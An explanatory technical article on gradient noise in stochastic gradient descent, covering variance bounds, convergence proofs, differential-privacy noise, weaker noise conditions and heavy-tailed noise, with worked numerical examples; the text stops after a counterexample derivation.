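# Gradient noise in stochastic gradient descent: why its variance must be bounded, and what the bound costs in privacy

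## What is gradient noise, and where does it come from?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training machine-learning models, including neural networks. It changes a model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, in many small steps. Each step relies on an estimate of the direction that would improve the model fastest, and the error in that estimate is the gradient noise. Some of the noise arises because each step uses only a few of the training examples. Engineers sometimes add more on purpose to protect the people whose data is used. The size of the noise matters in optimisation theory, which studies whether and how fast SGD reaches a good model, and in privacy research, which studies what an outsider could learn about the data.

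### The SGD update

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on one example. For n training examples, the quantity to minimise is the average

F(x) = (1/n) · [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x)],

where x is the list of all d parameters and fᵢ(x) is the loss on example i. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2018), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, call this average the empirical risk. They distinguish it from the expected risk, the average loss over every example the model might ever meet. Nobody can compute the expected risk without knowing the full distribution of the data, so in practice engineers minimise the empirical one.

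The gradient ∇F(x) is a vector of d slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises most steeply. Wu (2021), in *Private Gradient Descent*, compares the opposite direction to the path of a drop of water placed on a surface. Plain gradient descent follows that path in small steps, but every step requires a pass over all n examples. SGD uses a cheaper estimate gₜ in place of the full gradient:

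xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η gₜ

Here t counts the steps and η is the step size, also called the learning rate. In the simplest version, gₜ is the gradient for one example drawn at random, but more often it is the average gradient over a small random set of examples, called a mini-batch. The method goes back to a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro.

SGD can save a lot of computation because real data contain repetition. Bottou and colleagues imagine a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one. A full gradient step takes ten times as much computation on the larger set as on the smaller one but gives the same direction, while an SGD step takes the same amount on either set.

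Suppose the data are the four numbers 1, 2, 6 and 7, and the model is a single number x that should lie close to all of them. The loss on a data value a is ½(x − a)², so the gradient for that example is x − a. The full gradient is x − 4, and the best x is the average, 4. From x = 10 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to 9.4, while SGD moves to 9.1, 9.2, 9.6 or 9.7, depending on which number it draws.

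### Noise from sampling

The usual way to describe such an estimate is the additive noise model:

gₜ = ∇F(xₜ) + ξₜ, with E[ξₜ | xₜ] = 0

E is the expected value, so the second part means that the noise ξₜ averages to zero at whatever point the method has reached. In the toy problem at x = 10, the true gradient is 6 and the four possible estimates are 9, 8, 4 and 3. The noise is therefore +3, +2, −2 or −3, which averages to zero. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) uses the same decomposition, with the opposite sign for the noise, to treat SGD as gradient descent with a zero-mean disturbance at each step.

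An unbiased estimate can still be a bad one on any given step, and this becomes a bigger problem near the solution. At x = 4 the true gradient is zero, but the four examples have gradients of 3, 2, −2 and −3, so SGD moves away from the solution whichever one it draws. All four examples push x down when it is above 7, but between 1 and 7 some push it up and others push it down. Bottou and colleagues, who take a similar example from the optimisation theorist Dimitri Bertsekas, call this zone a "region of confusion". They use it to explain why, in practice, SGD often improves the model quickly during the first one or two passes over the data and then slows down drastically.

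The strength of sampling noise depends on the parameters. If some setting of the parameters fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero there, so the noise is zero too. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, call this interpolation and note that many neural networks with far more parameters than training examples reach it. Interpolation is impossible for the four numbers above, since no single x equals all of them.

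### Measuring the noise of a vector

With one parameter, the variance of zero-mean noise is the average of its square. In the toy problem that is (9 + 4 + 4 + 9)/4 = 6.5. With d parameters the noise is a vector, and its variance is the expected squared length, E‖ξ‖². The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared coordinates, so the variances of the coordinates add up. If each of the d coordinates carries independent noise of variance s², then

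E‖ξ‖² = s² + s² + … + s² = d·s².

Three coordinates, each with standard deviation s = 2, have a total variance of 12. A model with a million parameters and s = 0.01 in each has a total variance of 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100, which corresponds to a noise vector about 10 units long. If the true gradient has length 1, the noise is about ten times as long, but almost all of it is perpendicular to the gradient. Along the gradient, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The perpendicular part still raises the loss when the loss curves upwards in those directions.

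Larger batches reduce sampling noise. The average gradient of b independently drawn examples has 1/b the variance of a single example's gradient, so drawing four examples in the toy problem reduces the variance from 6.5 to about 1.6. This takes four times as much computation and only halves the typical length of the noise. A step that uses every example exactly once has no sampling noise.

### The shape of the loss

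How much damage a noisy step does depends on the surface it lands on, and optimisation theory sorts surfaces by a few properties.

A loss is *smooth* if its gradient changes gradually, in the sense that

‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for some constant L and every pair of points x and y. The parabola ½x² is smooth with L = 1. The V-shaped function |x| is not, since its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at the bottom. Without smoothness, Bottou and colleagues point out, the gradient at a point would be a poor indicator of how far to move.

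A loss F is *convex* if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, meaning that F(kx + (1 − k)y) ≤ kF(x) + (1 − k)F(y) for all x and y and every k between 0 and 1. A bowl is convex, and so is a level gutter, which has a whole line of lowest points. A loss is *strongly convex* if subtracting (μ/2)‖x‖² from it, for some μ > 0, leaves a convex function. This means that it curves upwards in every direction at least as sharply as some parabola. The gutter is not strongly convex because it is flat along its length. A differentiable, strongly convex function has exactly one lowest point. The toy problem is strongly convex, with μ = L = 1.

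A *stationary point* is any place where the gradient is zero, which on a landscape could be the bottom of a valley, the top of a hill or the middle of a mountain pass. If the loss is convex, every stationary point is a global minimum. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so gradient descent can settle in a local minimum that is far from the best one. Wu compares this to the earth's surface, where lakes and ponds lie at local minima and the global minimum is the bottom of the Mariana Trench. Theorems about non-convex training therefore usually concern how small the gradient becomes, not how close the model comes to the best possible loss.

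### Why a gradient needs protection

A gradient can reveal the data it was computed from. Take a linear model with squared loss, fᵢ(x) = ½(⟨φᵢ, x⟩ − yᵢ)², where φᵢ is one person's record, yᵢ is the value to predict and ⟨φᵢ, x⟩ is the model's prediction. The gradient is (⟨φᵢ, x⟩ − yᵢ)·φᵢ, the prediction error times the record. If the record holds a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, anyone who sees a non-zero gradient can read off those three numbers up to a common factor.

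This is a practical concern in federated learning, where phones, hospitals or other participants keep their data and send only model updates to a server. In each round, the server sends out the current parameters, the participants compute gradients or take several SGD steps on their own data, and the server averages the updates they return. The raw records stay with their owners, but the updates depend on them. Central training, with all the data in one place, has a related problem because the gradients shape the finished model, and its users may be able to extract traces of the data from it.

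Differential privacy (DP) is the most widely studied formal answer. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed it, according to NIST, the US standards institute. It requires that the output of a computation look almost the same whether or not any one unit of data took part. That unit, the privacy unit, may be a single example or everything that belongs to one user. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, state the definition as follows. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one unit and every set A of possible outputs,

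Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ.

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. When δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can increase the probability of any outcome by at most about 11 percent. With an ε of 1, the probability can grow by a factor of 2.7, and with an ε of 8, it can grow by a factor of almost 3,000. δ is a small additional probability allowed beyond that factor.

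The same condition limits what an observer can find out. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) presents it as a trade-off between two error rates for an observer who guesses from the output whether a given record was in the data. e^ε times the false alarm rate plus the miss rate must be at least 1 − δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an observer with a 5 percent false alarm rate must miss the record at least 86 percent of the time when it is there.

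### Clipping and privacy noise

A deterministic algorithm cannot meet this definition unless it ignores the data. Private training therefore needs randomness, usually Gaussian noise added to the gradients. Protecting the gradients is enough to protect the model, because no later computation on a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee. The guarantee must cover all the steps together, and each step uses up some of the privacy budget.

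Noise can only hide a contribution whose maximum size is known in advance. A single unusual example may have an enormous gradient, so private training first applies *clipping*, which shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C and leaves its direction alone:

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

With C = 1, clipping shortens the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, to (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. Clipping can also bias the gradient estimate, which the additive noise model leaves out. In the toy problem at x = 10, a threshold of 5 turns the gradients 9, 8, 4 and 3 into 5, 5, 4 and 3, and their average falls from 6 to 4.25. Adding zero-mean noise afterwards does not remove this bias.

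Once the trainer adds privacy noise, the gradient estimate contains noise from two independent sources, sampling and privacy, and their variances add. Räisä and colleagues split the variance of each coordinate of a private gradient into these two terms. In the toy problem without clipping, suppose a trainer adds Gaussian noise of variance 9 to the gradient of one random example. The total variance is 6.5 + 9 = 15.5. Using all four examples in every step removes the 6.5 from sampling and leaves only the noise the trainer added. Privacy noise of a fixed size also doesn't shrink as the fit improves. Its variance stays the same where the true gradient is zero, even if the model fits every example perfectly. Because the noise is added to every coordinate, its total variance grows with the number of parameters.

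The convergence proof in Wu's lecture notes requires the expected squared length of the gradient estimate to stay below a fixed number. Proofs of this kind limit the noise, often by bounding its variance. If no true gradient is longer than G, and each of the d coordinates receives privacy noise of variance σ², the expected squared length is at most G² + dσ². Any finite σ therefore satisfies the requirement, and the theorem still holds. But the error that the theorem allows grows with the limit on the expected squared length, and stronger privacy (a smaller ε) requires a larger σ for the same data and number of steps.

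## How does a variance bound make SGD converge?

A noisy step changes the loss in two ways. Moving against the true gradient lowers it, but where the surface curves upwards, the step also raises it by an amount that grows with the step's length. Noise makes the steps longer without improving their average direction. The standard convergence proof combines both effects in one inequality and uses the variance bound to limit the increase.

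### The one-step inequality

If F is L-smooth, its graph lies below a bowl of curvature L that touches it at x:

F(y) ≤ F(x) + ⟨∇F(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

An SGD step goes from x to y = x − ηg. Substituting this turns the right-hand side into F(x) − η⟨∇F(x), g⟩ + (η²L/2)‖g‖². Since g equals the true gradient on average, taking the expected value over the noise in this step turns the middle term into −η‖∇F(x)‖². Bottou and colleagues build their convergence theorems on the result:

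E[F(xₜ₊₁)] − F(xₜ) ≤ −η‖∇F(xₜ)‖² + (η²L/2)·E‖gₜ‖²

The term −η‖∇F‖² is the expected progress, and (η²L/2)·E‖g‖² is the expected damage. Zero-mean noise has no effect on the progress. It does affect the damage, because the expected squared length of the estimate is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance:

E‖gₜ‖² = ‖∇F(xₜ)‖² + E‖ξₜ‖²

In the problem with the four numbers 1, 2, 6 and 7, L is 1 and the variance is 6.5 at every x. Take a step size of 0.1. At x = 10 the true gradient is 6, so the expected progress is 0.1 × 36 = 3.6 and the expected damage is 0.005 × (36 + 6.5), or about 0.21. At x = 4.5 the true gradient is 0.5. The expected progress there is 0.025, which is less than the expected damage of 0.034, so a step from there makes the model worse on average. Expected progress and expected damage are equal at a distance of about 0.58 from the optimum.

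Now suppose that the variance never exceeds a fixed number σ². (Here σ² limits the variance of the whole noise vector, not of a single coordinate.) For step sizes up to 1/L, the part of the damage that comes from the true gradient cancels at most half of the progress, which leaves

E[F(xₜ₊₁)] − F(xₜ) ≤ −(η/2)‖∇F(xₜ)‖² + η²Lσ²/2

Adding up these inequalities over T steps cancels all the intermediate losses. In total the loss can fall by at most Δ = F(x₀) − F_inf, where F_inf is a value that the loss never goes below. Rearranging gives a limit on the average squared gradient over the run:

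(1/T)·Σ E‖∇F(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + ηLσ²

The addition works because the variance bound holds at every point SGD might visit, and its path is random, so we can't know those points in advance. The noise adds at most η²Lσ²/2 to the expected loss at each step, and therefore at most Tη²Lσ²/2 over T steps. If the variance could grow without limit along the path, the total increase from noise might exceed any amount of progress, and the inequality would no longer rule out a loss that rises forever.

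### A fixed step size leaves an error floor

As T grows, the term 2Δ/(ηT) goes to zero, leaving ηLσ² as the error floor for the average squared gradient. This floor is proportional to both the step size η and the variance σ².

For strongly convex losses, a similar floor applies to the loss itself. Strong convexity implies that 2μ(F(x) − F*) ≤ ‖∇F(x)‖², where F* is the lowest possible loss. A high loss therefore guarantees a steep slope. Inserting this into the one-step inequality gives

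E[F(xₜ₊₁) − F*] ≤ (1 − ημ)·E[F(xₜ) − F*] + η²Lσ²/2

Every step removes a fraction ημ of the remaining error and adds a fixed amount. The two balance when the error equals ηLσ²/(2μ). Starting from a larger error, SGD approaches this level at a geometric rate and then has no guarantee of further progress.

Halving the step size halves the floor but roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach it. A larger batch also lowers the floor, since averaging b examples divides the variance by b. Bottou and colleagues compare this with using single examples and a step size b times smaller, which leads to the same floor. The single-example version needs b times as many steps, but each step takes 1/b as much computation, so the total is about equal. In practice the large batch is often faster because a graphics processor can handle many examples at once.

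Engineers often run SGD with a fixed step size until progress stalls, then reduce the step size and continue. The same paper analyzes a version of this in which the trainer halves the step size whenever the expected error falls to twice the current floor. Each stage lasts about ln 3/(ημ) steps, so every halving doubles the length of the next stage. Over the whole run, doubling the number of steps halves the error.

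### Shrinking the steps removes the floor

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, reached a similar conclusion from a different problem, in which an experimenter wants to find the level at which the average response equals a given target. Each trial returns a noisy response, and the experimenter adjusts the level after every trial. Minimising a convex loss with one parameter has the same form, with the slope of the loss as the response and zero as the target.

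Robbins and Monro proved that the successive levels tend to the solution in probability. Karandikar and Vidyasagar (2024), in *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation*, restate the assumptions. The noise has zero mean and a variance below a fixed number, and the step sizes satisfy

Σ ηₜ = ∞ and Σ ηₜ² < ∞

Repeating the addition above with changing step sizes, all at most 1/L, shows what these conditions do:

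Σ ηₜ·E‖∇F(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ + Lσ²·Σ ηₜ²

The total effect of the noise is finite because Σηₜ² is finite. Since Σηₜ is infinite, the expected squared gradient cannot stay above any positive level, as that would make the left-hand side infinite. The steps 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … meet both conditions, since their sum grows without limit while the sum of their squares is about 1.64. A fixed step size does not meet both, because the sum of its squares is infinite.

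Step sizes can also shrink too quickly. On the loss F(x) = x²/2 without noise, step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on multiply the distance to the minimum by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. The product of all these factors is 1/2, so gradient descent converges to the point halfway between its start and the minimum.

The sum of the squared steps doesn't have to be finite for the weighted average of the squared gradients to tend to zero. If the steps are proportional to 1/√t, the sum of their squares grows without bound, like ln T, but the sum of the steps grows much faster, like √T, so the average still tends to zero.

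### How fast SGD converges

For strongly convex losses, Bottou and colleagues prove a rate of O(1/T), meaning that the expected error after T steps is at most a constant divided by T. The steps must have the form β/(γ + t), with β greater than 1/μ and γ large enough to keep the first step within its limit. With β = 2/μ and a good starting point, the error after t steps is at most

2Lσ²/(μ²(γ + t))

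Ten times the variance therefore requires about ten times as many steps for the same error. According to earlier work that Bottou and colleagues cite, no method that uses only T noisy gradients can guarantee an error of smaller order than 1/T on this class of problems. SGD matches that limit up to constant factors.

However, the rate depends on a good estimate of μ. If the trainer overestimates it, β is too small and convergence can become extremely slow. Bottou and colleagues cite a noise-free, one-parameter quadratic on which this mistake leaves the distance to the solution above 0.01 after a billion steps. With steps of 1/t and μ = 0.2, the distance shrinks only like t^(−0.2).

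For nonconvex losses, the best fixed step size depends on the planned number of steps. Choosing η = √(2Δ/(Lσ²T)) balances the two terms in the bound on the average squared gradient, and both then equal √(2ΔLσ²/T). The squared gradient norm therefore falls as O(1/√T), provided that T is large enough for this η to stay below 1/L. To bring the expected length of the gradient down to ε, this bound asks for

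T = 8ΔLσ²/ε⁴

With Δ = L = σ² = 1, reaching a gradient of length 0.1 requires 80,000 steps, and reaching one of length 0.01 requires 800 million. The guarantee covers the average over the run, so it applies to a point picked at random from the path, but not necessarily to the last one.

No algorithm can improve on the fourth power in general. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2019) that every randomised algorithm needs at least a constant times ΔLσ²/ε⁴ noisy gradients in the worst case, assuming an L-smooth loss and unbiased gradient estimates with variance at most σ². Their proof uses a loss function whose coordinates form a chain. An algorithm must find about ΔL/ε² of them one after another before the gradient becomes small, and even an exact gradient reveals only the next one.

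Noise then slows the discovery of each coordinate. The gradient estimate along the next coordinate is usually zero. With a small probability p, it is the true slope multiplied by 1/p, which makes the estimate correct on average. The slope is of order ε, so the variance is about ε²/p. A variance bound of σ² therefore allows p to be as small as ε²/σ², in which case the algorithm needs about σ²/ε² steps to discover each coordinate. Multiplying this by the number of coordinates gives the result.

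The best algorithms need fewer steps on convex losses, because the steps needed to search and the steps needed to average out the noise add instead of multiplying. SGD does not get this improvement. Arjevani and colleagues cite a proof by Yoel Drori and Ohad Shamir that SGD needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to find a small gradient even on convex functions.

A faster class of methods for nonconvex losses computes the gradient for the same random example at two different points, which gives a much less noisy estimate of how the gradient changes. These methods need only about 1/ε³ gradients if the gradient estimates vary smoothly from point to point, on average over the examples. Arjevani and colleagues showed that this is also optimal, and that the improvement requires the individual estimates to be smooth in this sense.

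### A quadratic example

The loss F(x) = x²/2 is simple enough to replace these bounds with exact values. Its gradient is x, so SGD follows

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)xₜ − ηξₜ

Suppose that the noise is independent from step to step and has variance σ². Each step multiplies the variance of x by (1 − η)² and adds η²σ². In the long run the variance of x settles at the value v that solves v = (1 − η)²v + η²σ², which is

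v = ησ²/(2 − η)

With η = 0.1 and σ² = 1, v is about 0.053, so x typically ends up about 0.23 away from the minimum. The expected loss is half the variance, about 0.026. The general theorem's bound is 0.05 here, about twice the actual value. Each step shrinks the effect of the starting point by 10 percent, so reducing it 100-fold takes about 44 steps.

Raising σ² to 100 with the same step size would raise the floor to 5.3. To keep the old floor, the trainer must lower η to about 0.00105. The same 100-fold reduction then takes about 4,400 steps, so training takes about 100 times as long when the variance is 100 times larger.

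With steps of 1/t, starting at t = 1, the first step cancels the starting point completely. After t steps, the iterate is minus the average of all the noise so far:

xₜ₊₁ = −(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₜ)/t

The variance of the average after t steps is σ²/t, which approaches zero as t grows. It reaches 0.053 after 19 steps if σ² = 1 and after 1,900 steps if σ² = 100. In this example, the convergence of SGD is the law of large numbers, the theorem that averages of many independent measurements approach their expected value. *Revisiting Stochastic Approximation and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Karandikar, Rao and Vidyasagar, 2025) builds a general theory from this case. The theory also covers some noise with infinite variance, because the law of large numbers can hold even then.

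### Noise that grows over time

The variance bound has to hold at every step, and the averaging formula shows what can happen if the noise keeps getting stronger. Suppose the noise at step s has variance s. The variance of the average is then

(1 + 2 + … + t)/t² = (t + 1)/(2t)

This approaches 1/2 as the run gets longer, because each new noise term is just large enough to cancel the benefit of averaging over one more step.

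Slower growth in the variance only delays convergence. If the noise at step s has variance √s, the variance of the average falls roughly like 2/(3√t). It takes about 1,100 steps to reach 0.02, compared with 50 steps for noise of constant variance 1. The average still converges whenever the variance grows like s^a with a below 1, but the delay gets longer as a approaches 1.

Karandikar and Vidyasagar prove a general version for unbiased estimates. They bound the variance at step t by Mₜ² times one plus the current loss, where Mₜ² may grow over time. If Σηₜ² and Σηₜ²Mₜ² are both finite, the loss converges. It converges to the minimum if Σηₜ is also infinite and a small gradient implies a loss close to the minimum. With steps of 1/t and variance proportional to t, Σηₜ²Mₜ² is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so their guarantee stops applying at the same variance growth rate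 where the average in the example stops converging.

Smaller steps can still make SGD converge in that case, but only very slowly. On the quadratic, the trainer can weight the noisy gradient at step s by 1/s, in inverse proportion to its variance. This corresponds to steps of size 1/(t·Hₜ), where Hₜ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t. The variance of x is then 1/Hₜ, which falls about as slowly as 1/ln t. It takes about 100 million steps to reach 0.053, compared with 19 steps when the noise had a constant variance of 1.

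Growing variance is not just a theoretical curiosity. In 1952, a year after Robbins and Monro, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz studied a method for cases where the experimenter can measure the loss but not its slope. It estimates the slope from two noisy measurements at x + c and x − c:

[measured F(x + c) − measured F(x − c)]/(2c)

The bias of this estimate disappears only as c shrinks to zero, but dividing by a small c magnifies the measurement errors, so the variance grows like 1/c². Convergence therefore requires c to shrink slowly enough that Σ(ηₜ/cₜ)² is finite, and quickly enough that the accumulated bias Σηₜcₜ is also finite. With ηₜ = 1/t, choosing cₜ = t^(−1/4) satisfies both conditions, and the variance then grows like √t.

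### How loose can the bound be?

So far we have assumed that the noise variance is at most σ² at every point x. Noise added on purpose can easily meet this condition, because the trainer can fix its variance in advance, but sampling noise often violates it.

Gradient noise can have unbounded variance even in plain linear regression. Take a model with one parameter x and two training records, one with φ = 1 and y = 3 and the other with φ = 2 and y = 1. Their gradients are x − 3 and 4x − 2, and the true gradient is their average, 2.5(x − 1), so the optimum is x = 1. The noise is plus or minus (1.5x + 0.5), depending on which record SGD draws. Its variance is 4 at the optimum, 289 at x = 11, and 23,104 at x = 101. No fixed σ² bounds the variance for every x, as *Dual Averaging Converges for Nonconvex Smooth Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out for least squares in general. The variance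 in the earlier problem with four numbers is bounded only because all its examples have the same curvature.

A natural repair is to let the variance grow where the loss is steep. Bottou and colleagues assume that

E‖ξ‖² ≤ M + M_V·‖∇F(x)‖²

The regression problem satisfies this with M = 8 and M_V = 0.72. The proof barely changes, because the extra noise and the progress are both proportional to the squared gradient, and a small enough step keeps the progress larger. The step size must be at most 1/(L(1 + M_V)), which is about 0.23 in this example instead of 0.4, and M replaces σ² in the error floor. If M is zero, there is no floor, and SGD with a fixed step size converges to the solution at a geometric rate on strongly convex losses.

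Without a limit on the step size, SGD can diverge. *Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent* (Larsson and Michelusi, 2025) gives an example in which each step halves x and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 + (√3/2)|x|. x would quickly shrink to zero without the noise, but the noise makes its mean squared distance from zero grow by at least 1 at every step. The example is equivalent to SGD on x²/2 with a step size of 1/2 and gradient noise of standard deviation 2 + √3|x|. For a general step size η, the contraction and the part of the noise proportional to |x| together multiply the mean squared distance by 1 − 2η + 4η². This factor is 1 at η = 1/2 and less than 1 for any smaller step, so with a smaller step the mean squared distance converges to a finite floor.

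Yet the growth condition also fails on some simple problems. Two examples can have large gradients that point in opposite directions and nearly cancel, in which case the noise is strong although the average slope is small. Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World*, proved that a sum of only two functions can violate the condition in every form, whatever constants one chooses. They proposed a weaker one, known as expected smoothness or the ABC condition after its three constants:

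E‖g‖² ≤ 2A(F(x) − F_inf) + B‖∇F(x)‖² + C

The ABC condition lets the noise grow with the loss, even where the slope is small. Its main advantage is that it often needs no separate assumption. A gradient step of size 1/Lᵢ on an Lᵢ-smooth function fᵢ lowers it by at least ‖∇fᵢ‖²/(2Lᵢ). Since fᵢ cannot fall below its lower limit, its gradient can be large only where fᵢ is far above that limit. Averaging this over all examples gives the ABC condition with A equal to the largest Lᵢ and B = 0. The constant C depends on how far the lowest average loss is above the average of the examples' individual minima. In the regression problem, the model cannot fit both records perfectly, and the calculation gives A = 4 and C = 10.

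Khaled and Richtárik still obtain the 1/ε⁴ rate for nonconvex losses. Their bound contains a factor of (1 + LAη²)^T, which could grow exponentially with T, but step sizes of at most 1/√(LAT) keep it below 3. They also prove a 1/T rate under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ½‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ μ(F(x) − F*). All strongly convex losses satisfy this condition, as do some nonconvex ones, such as x² + 3 sin²x, whose slope rises and falls but is zero only at the minimum.

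They also tested how well the ABC condition describes real gradients, using logistic regression with a nonconvex penalty on a data set of 32,561 examples. They measured the average squared gradient every five steps during 500 steps of SGD, then fitted the ABC and growth conditions to the measurements. The mean squared error was 0.41 for the ABC condition and 0.57 for the growth condition. This improvement is modest and comes from one data set, so the stronger argument for the ABC condition is that it holds automatically for smooth losses.

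When the individual losses are convex as well as smooth, these properties already limit the noise, so a recent line of research makes no assumption about the variance. *Bias-Optimal Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025), part of this research, gives convergence rates for the average of the points that SGD visits. When it appeared, it was unclear whether similar rates hold for the last point.

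Alacaoglu, Malitsky and Wright (2025), in *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization*, return to an older and still weaker condition, which Julius Blum used in 1954 and E. G. Gladyshev in 1965. It lets the noise grow with the squared distance from a reference point such as the start x₀:

E‖g‖² ≤ B²‖x − x₀‖² + G²

If the loss is smooth and has a minimum, the ABC condition implies the Blum–Gladyshev condition. The converse is false, as a small version of an example by Alacaoglu and colleagues shows. Let F(x) = ¼(x₁ − x₂)², which is at its minimum everywhere on the line x₁ = x₂, and let the gradient estimate use one randomly chosen coordinate of x at a time. At the point (s, s) the true gradient is zero, but the estimate is either (s, −s) or (−s, s), so its variance is 2s². The Blum–Gladyshev condition allows this growth, but the ABC condition fails when s is large because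 it limits the variance to the constant C everywhere on the line.

Under this weaker condition, the usual proof breaks down for losses that are convex but not strongly convex, because nothing pulls SGD back when it drifts away. Adding such a pull solves the problem:

xₜ₊₁ = βₜx₀ + (1 − βₜ)xₜ − ηₜgₜ

Gergely Neu and Nneka Okolo showed in 2024 that this anchoring, with βₜ = 1/T and a step size proportional to 1/√T, gives an expected loss within O(1/√T) of the minimum, the best possible rate for convex losses. Alacaoglu and colleagues extended the method to values of βₜ and ηₜ that change during training, so the trainer doesn't have to choose the number of steps in advance.

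Unbounded variance slows convergence more when the loss is nonconvex. Fazla, Kaya and colleagues (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance* that, under the Blum–Gladyshev condition, the worst-case number of noisy gradients needed to bring the gradient down to ε rises from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε⁶. In their construction, the algorithm must first cross a long slope only slightly steeper than ε. The loss can fall by at most Δ in total, so this slope can be about Δ/ε long. The hard chain of coordinates begins only at the far end, where the variance has grown to about B²Δ²/ε². Putting this variance into the earlier lower bound of ΔLσ²/ε⁴ gives B²LΔ³/ε⁶. Making the gradient ten times smaller then requires a million times as many steps instead of 10,000 times as many.

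Fazla and colleagues also give an anchored method that matches this limit. Each stage minimises the loss plus a penalty on the squared distance from the current anchor, then moves the anchor to a new point.

For smooth losses with a minimum, each condition in this table includes the ones above it as special cases.

| Condition | Limit on the noise | What it permits | Guarantee for nonconvex losses |
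|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bound | E‖ξ‖² ≤ σ² | Noise up to one maximum strength everywhere | About 1/ε⁴ steps |
| Growth with the gradient (Bottou and colleagues) | E‖ξ‖² ≤ M + M_V‖∇F‖² | Stronger noise where the loss is steep | About 1/ε⁴ steps, with a tighter limit on the step size |
| ABC or expected smoothness (Khaled and Richtárik) | E‖g‖² ≤ 2A(F − F_inf) + B‖∇F‖² + C | Stronger noise where the loss is high, even if it is flat there | About 1/ε⁴ steps, with larger constants |
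| Blum–Gladyshev (Alacaoglu and colleagues) | E‖g‖² ≤ B²‖x − x₀‖² + G² | Stronger noise far from the start, even where the loss is low | About 1/ε⁶ steps, with anchoring |

Common models can break even these weaker conditions. *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Patel, Zhang and Tian, 2021) constructs a simple feed-forward network and a simple recurrent network whose gradient noise has no uniform variance bound. Their losses are also not L-smooth for any L, so the automatic argument for the ABC condition does not apply.

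Their third example is Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, and it violates the first three conditions in the table. The model predicts a count with an exponential function of the parameter, so the gradients grow very quickly. When the input and the count are independent Poisson variables with mean 1, the best parameter value is 0. The expected squared gradient is about 37,000 when the parameter is 1 and about 6 × 10²⁶ when it is 2. This growth exceeds any multiple of the squared distance, so the Blum–Gladyshev condition also fails.

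Patel and colleagues nevertheless prove that on all three models, SGD with suitably shrinking steps either converges to a stationary point or moves off to infinity, with probability one. They require only that the noise has some finite limit within every bounded region, however fast that limit grows from one region to the next. Under a further condition that links the noise to the shape of the loss, the loss converges to a finite value even if the parameters diverge. They give no rate of convergence and argue that none is possible at this level of generality, because for any proposed rate one can construct a loss, a noise process and a starting point that violate it.

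## Does SGD fail when the noise variance is infinite?

Even the loosest noise conditions described so far keep the variance finite at each point. The one-step inequality depends on this because it includes the expected damage from each step, (η²L/2)·E‖g‖². If the variance is infinite, this term is infinite however small the step, and the inequality no longer limits the loss. Yamada, Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise*, identify this term as the point where the standard proof fails. Proofs from 2025 and 2026 show that unmodified SGD can still converge, although it needs more steps than clipped SGD on nonconvex losses. Many researchers had believed for several years that only a modified version could converge.

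### What infinite variance looks like

Noise from a two-sided Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5 is positive or negative with equal probability, and its size exceeds y with probability y^(−1.5) for every y ≥ 1. Half of the draws have a size below 1.6, one in a thousand exceeds 100, and one in a million exceeds 10,000.

The squares of these rare draws grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Draws of size up to 100 contribute 27 to the variance, draws up to 10,000 contribute 297, and draws up to a million contribute about 3,000, and the total keeps growing without limit. The variance of a sample of n draws is finite, but it tends to grow like n^(1/3) instead of converging.

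Theorists therefore replace the variance bound with a weaker condition:

E‖ξ‖^p ≤ σ^p for some p between 1 and 2

The left-hand side is the p-th moment of the noise. Setting p = 2 gives the usual variance bound, while a smaller p gives large draws less weight. The Pareto noise above has a finite p-th moment for every p below 1.5; for example, the expected value of |ξ|^1.25 is 6. Noise that satisfies the condition only for some p below 2 is heavy-tailed.

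### The counterexample

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, gave a short proof that SGD can fail under heavy-tailed noise. They took the loss x²/2 from the earlier quadratic example and added zero-mean noise with infinite variance. Squaring the update xₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)xₜ − ηξₜ and taking the expected value over the noise in the current step gives

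E[xₜ₊₁² | xₜ] = (1 − η)²xₜ² − 2η(1 − η)xₜ·E[ξₜ] + η²·E[ξₜ²]

The middle term is zero because the noise has zero mean. The first term cannot be negative, and the last is infinite. Since the gradient at x is x, the expected squared gradient is infinite after every step.

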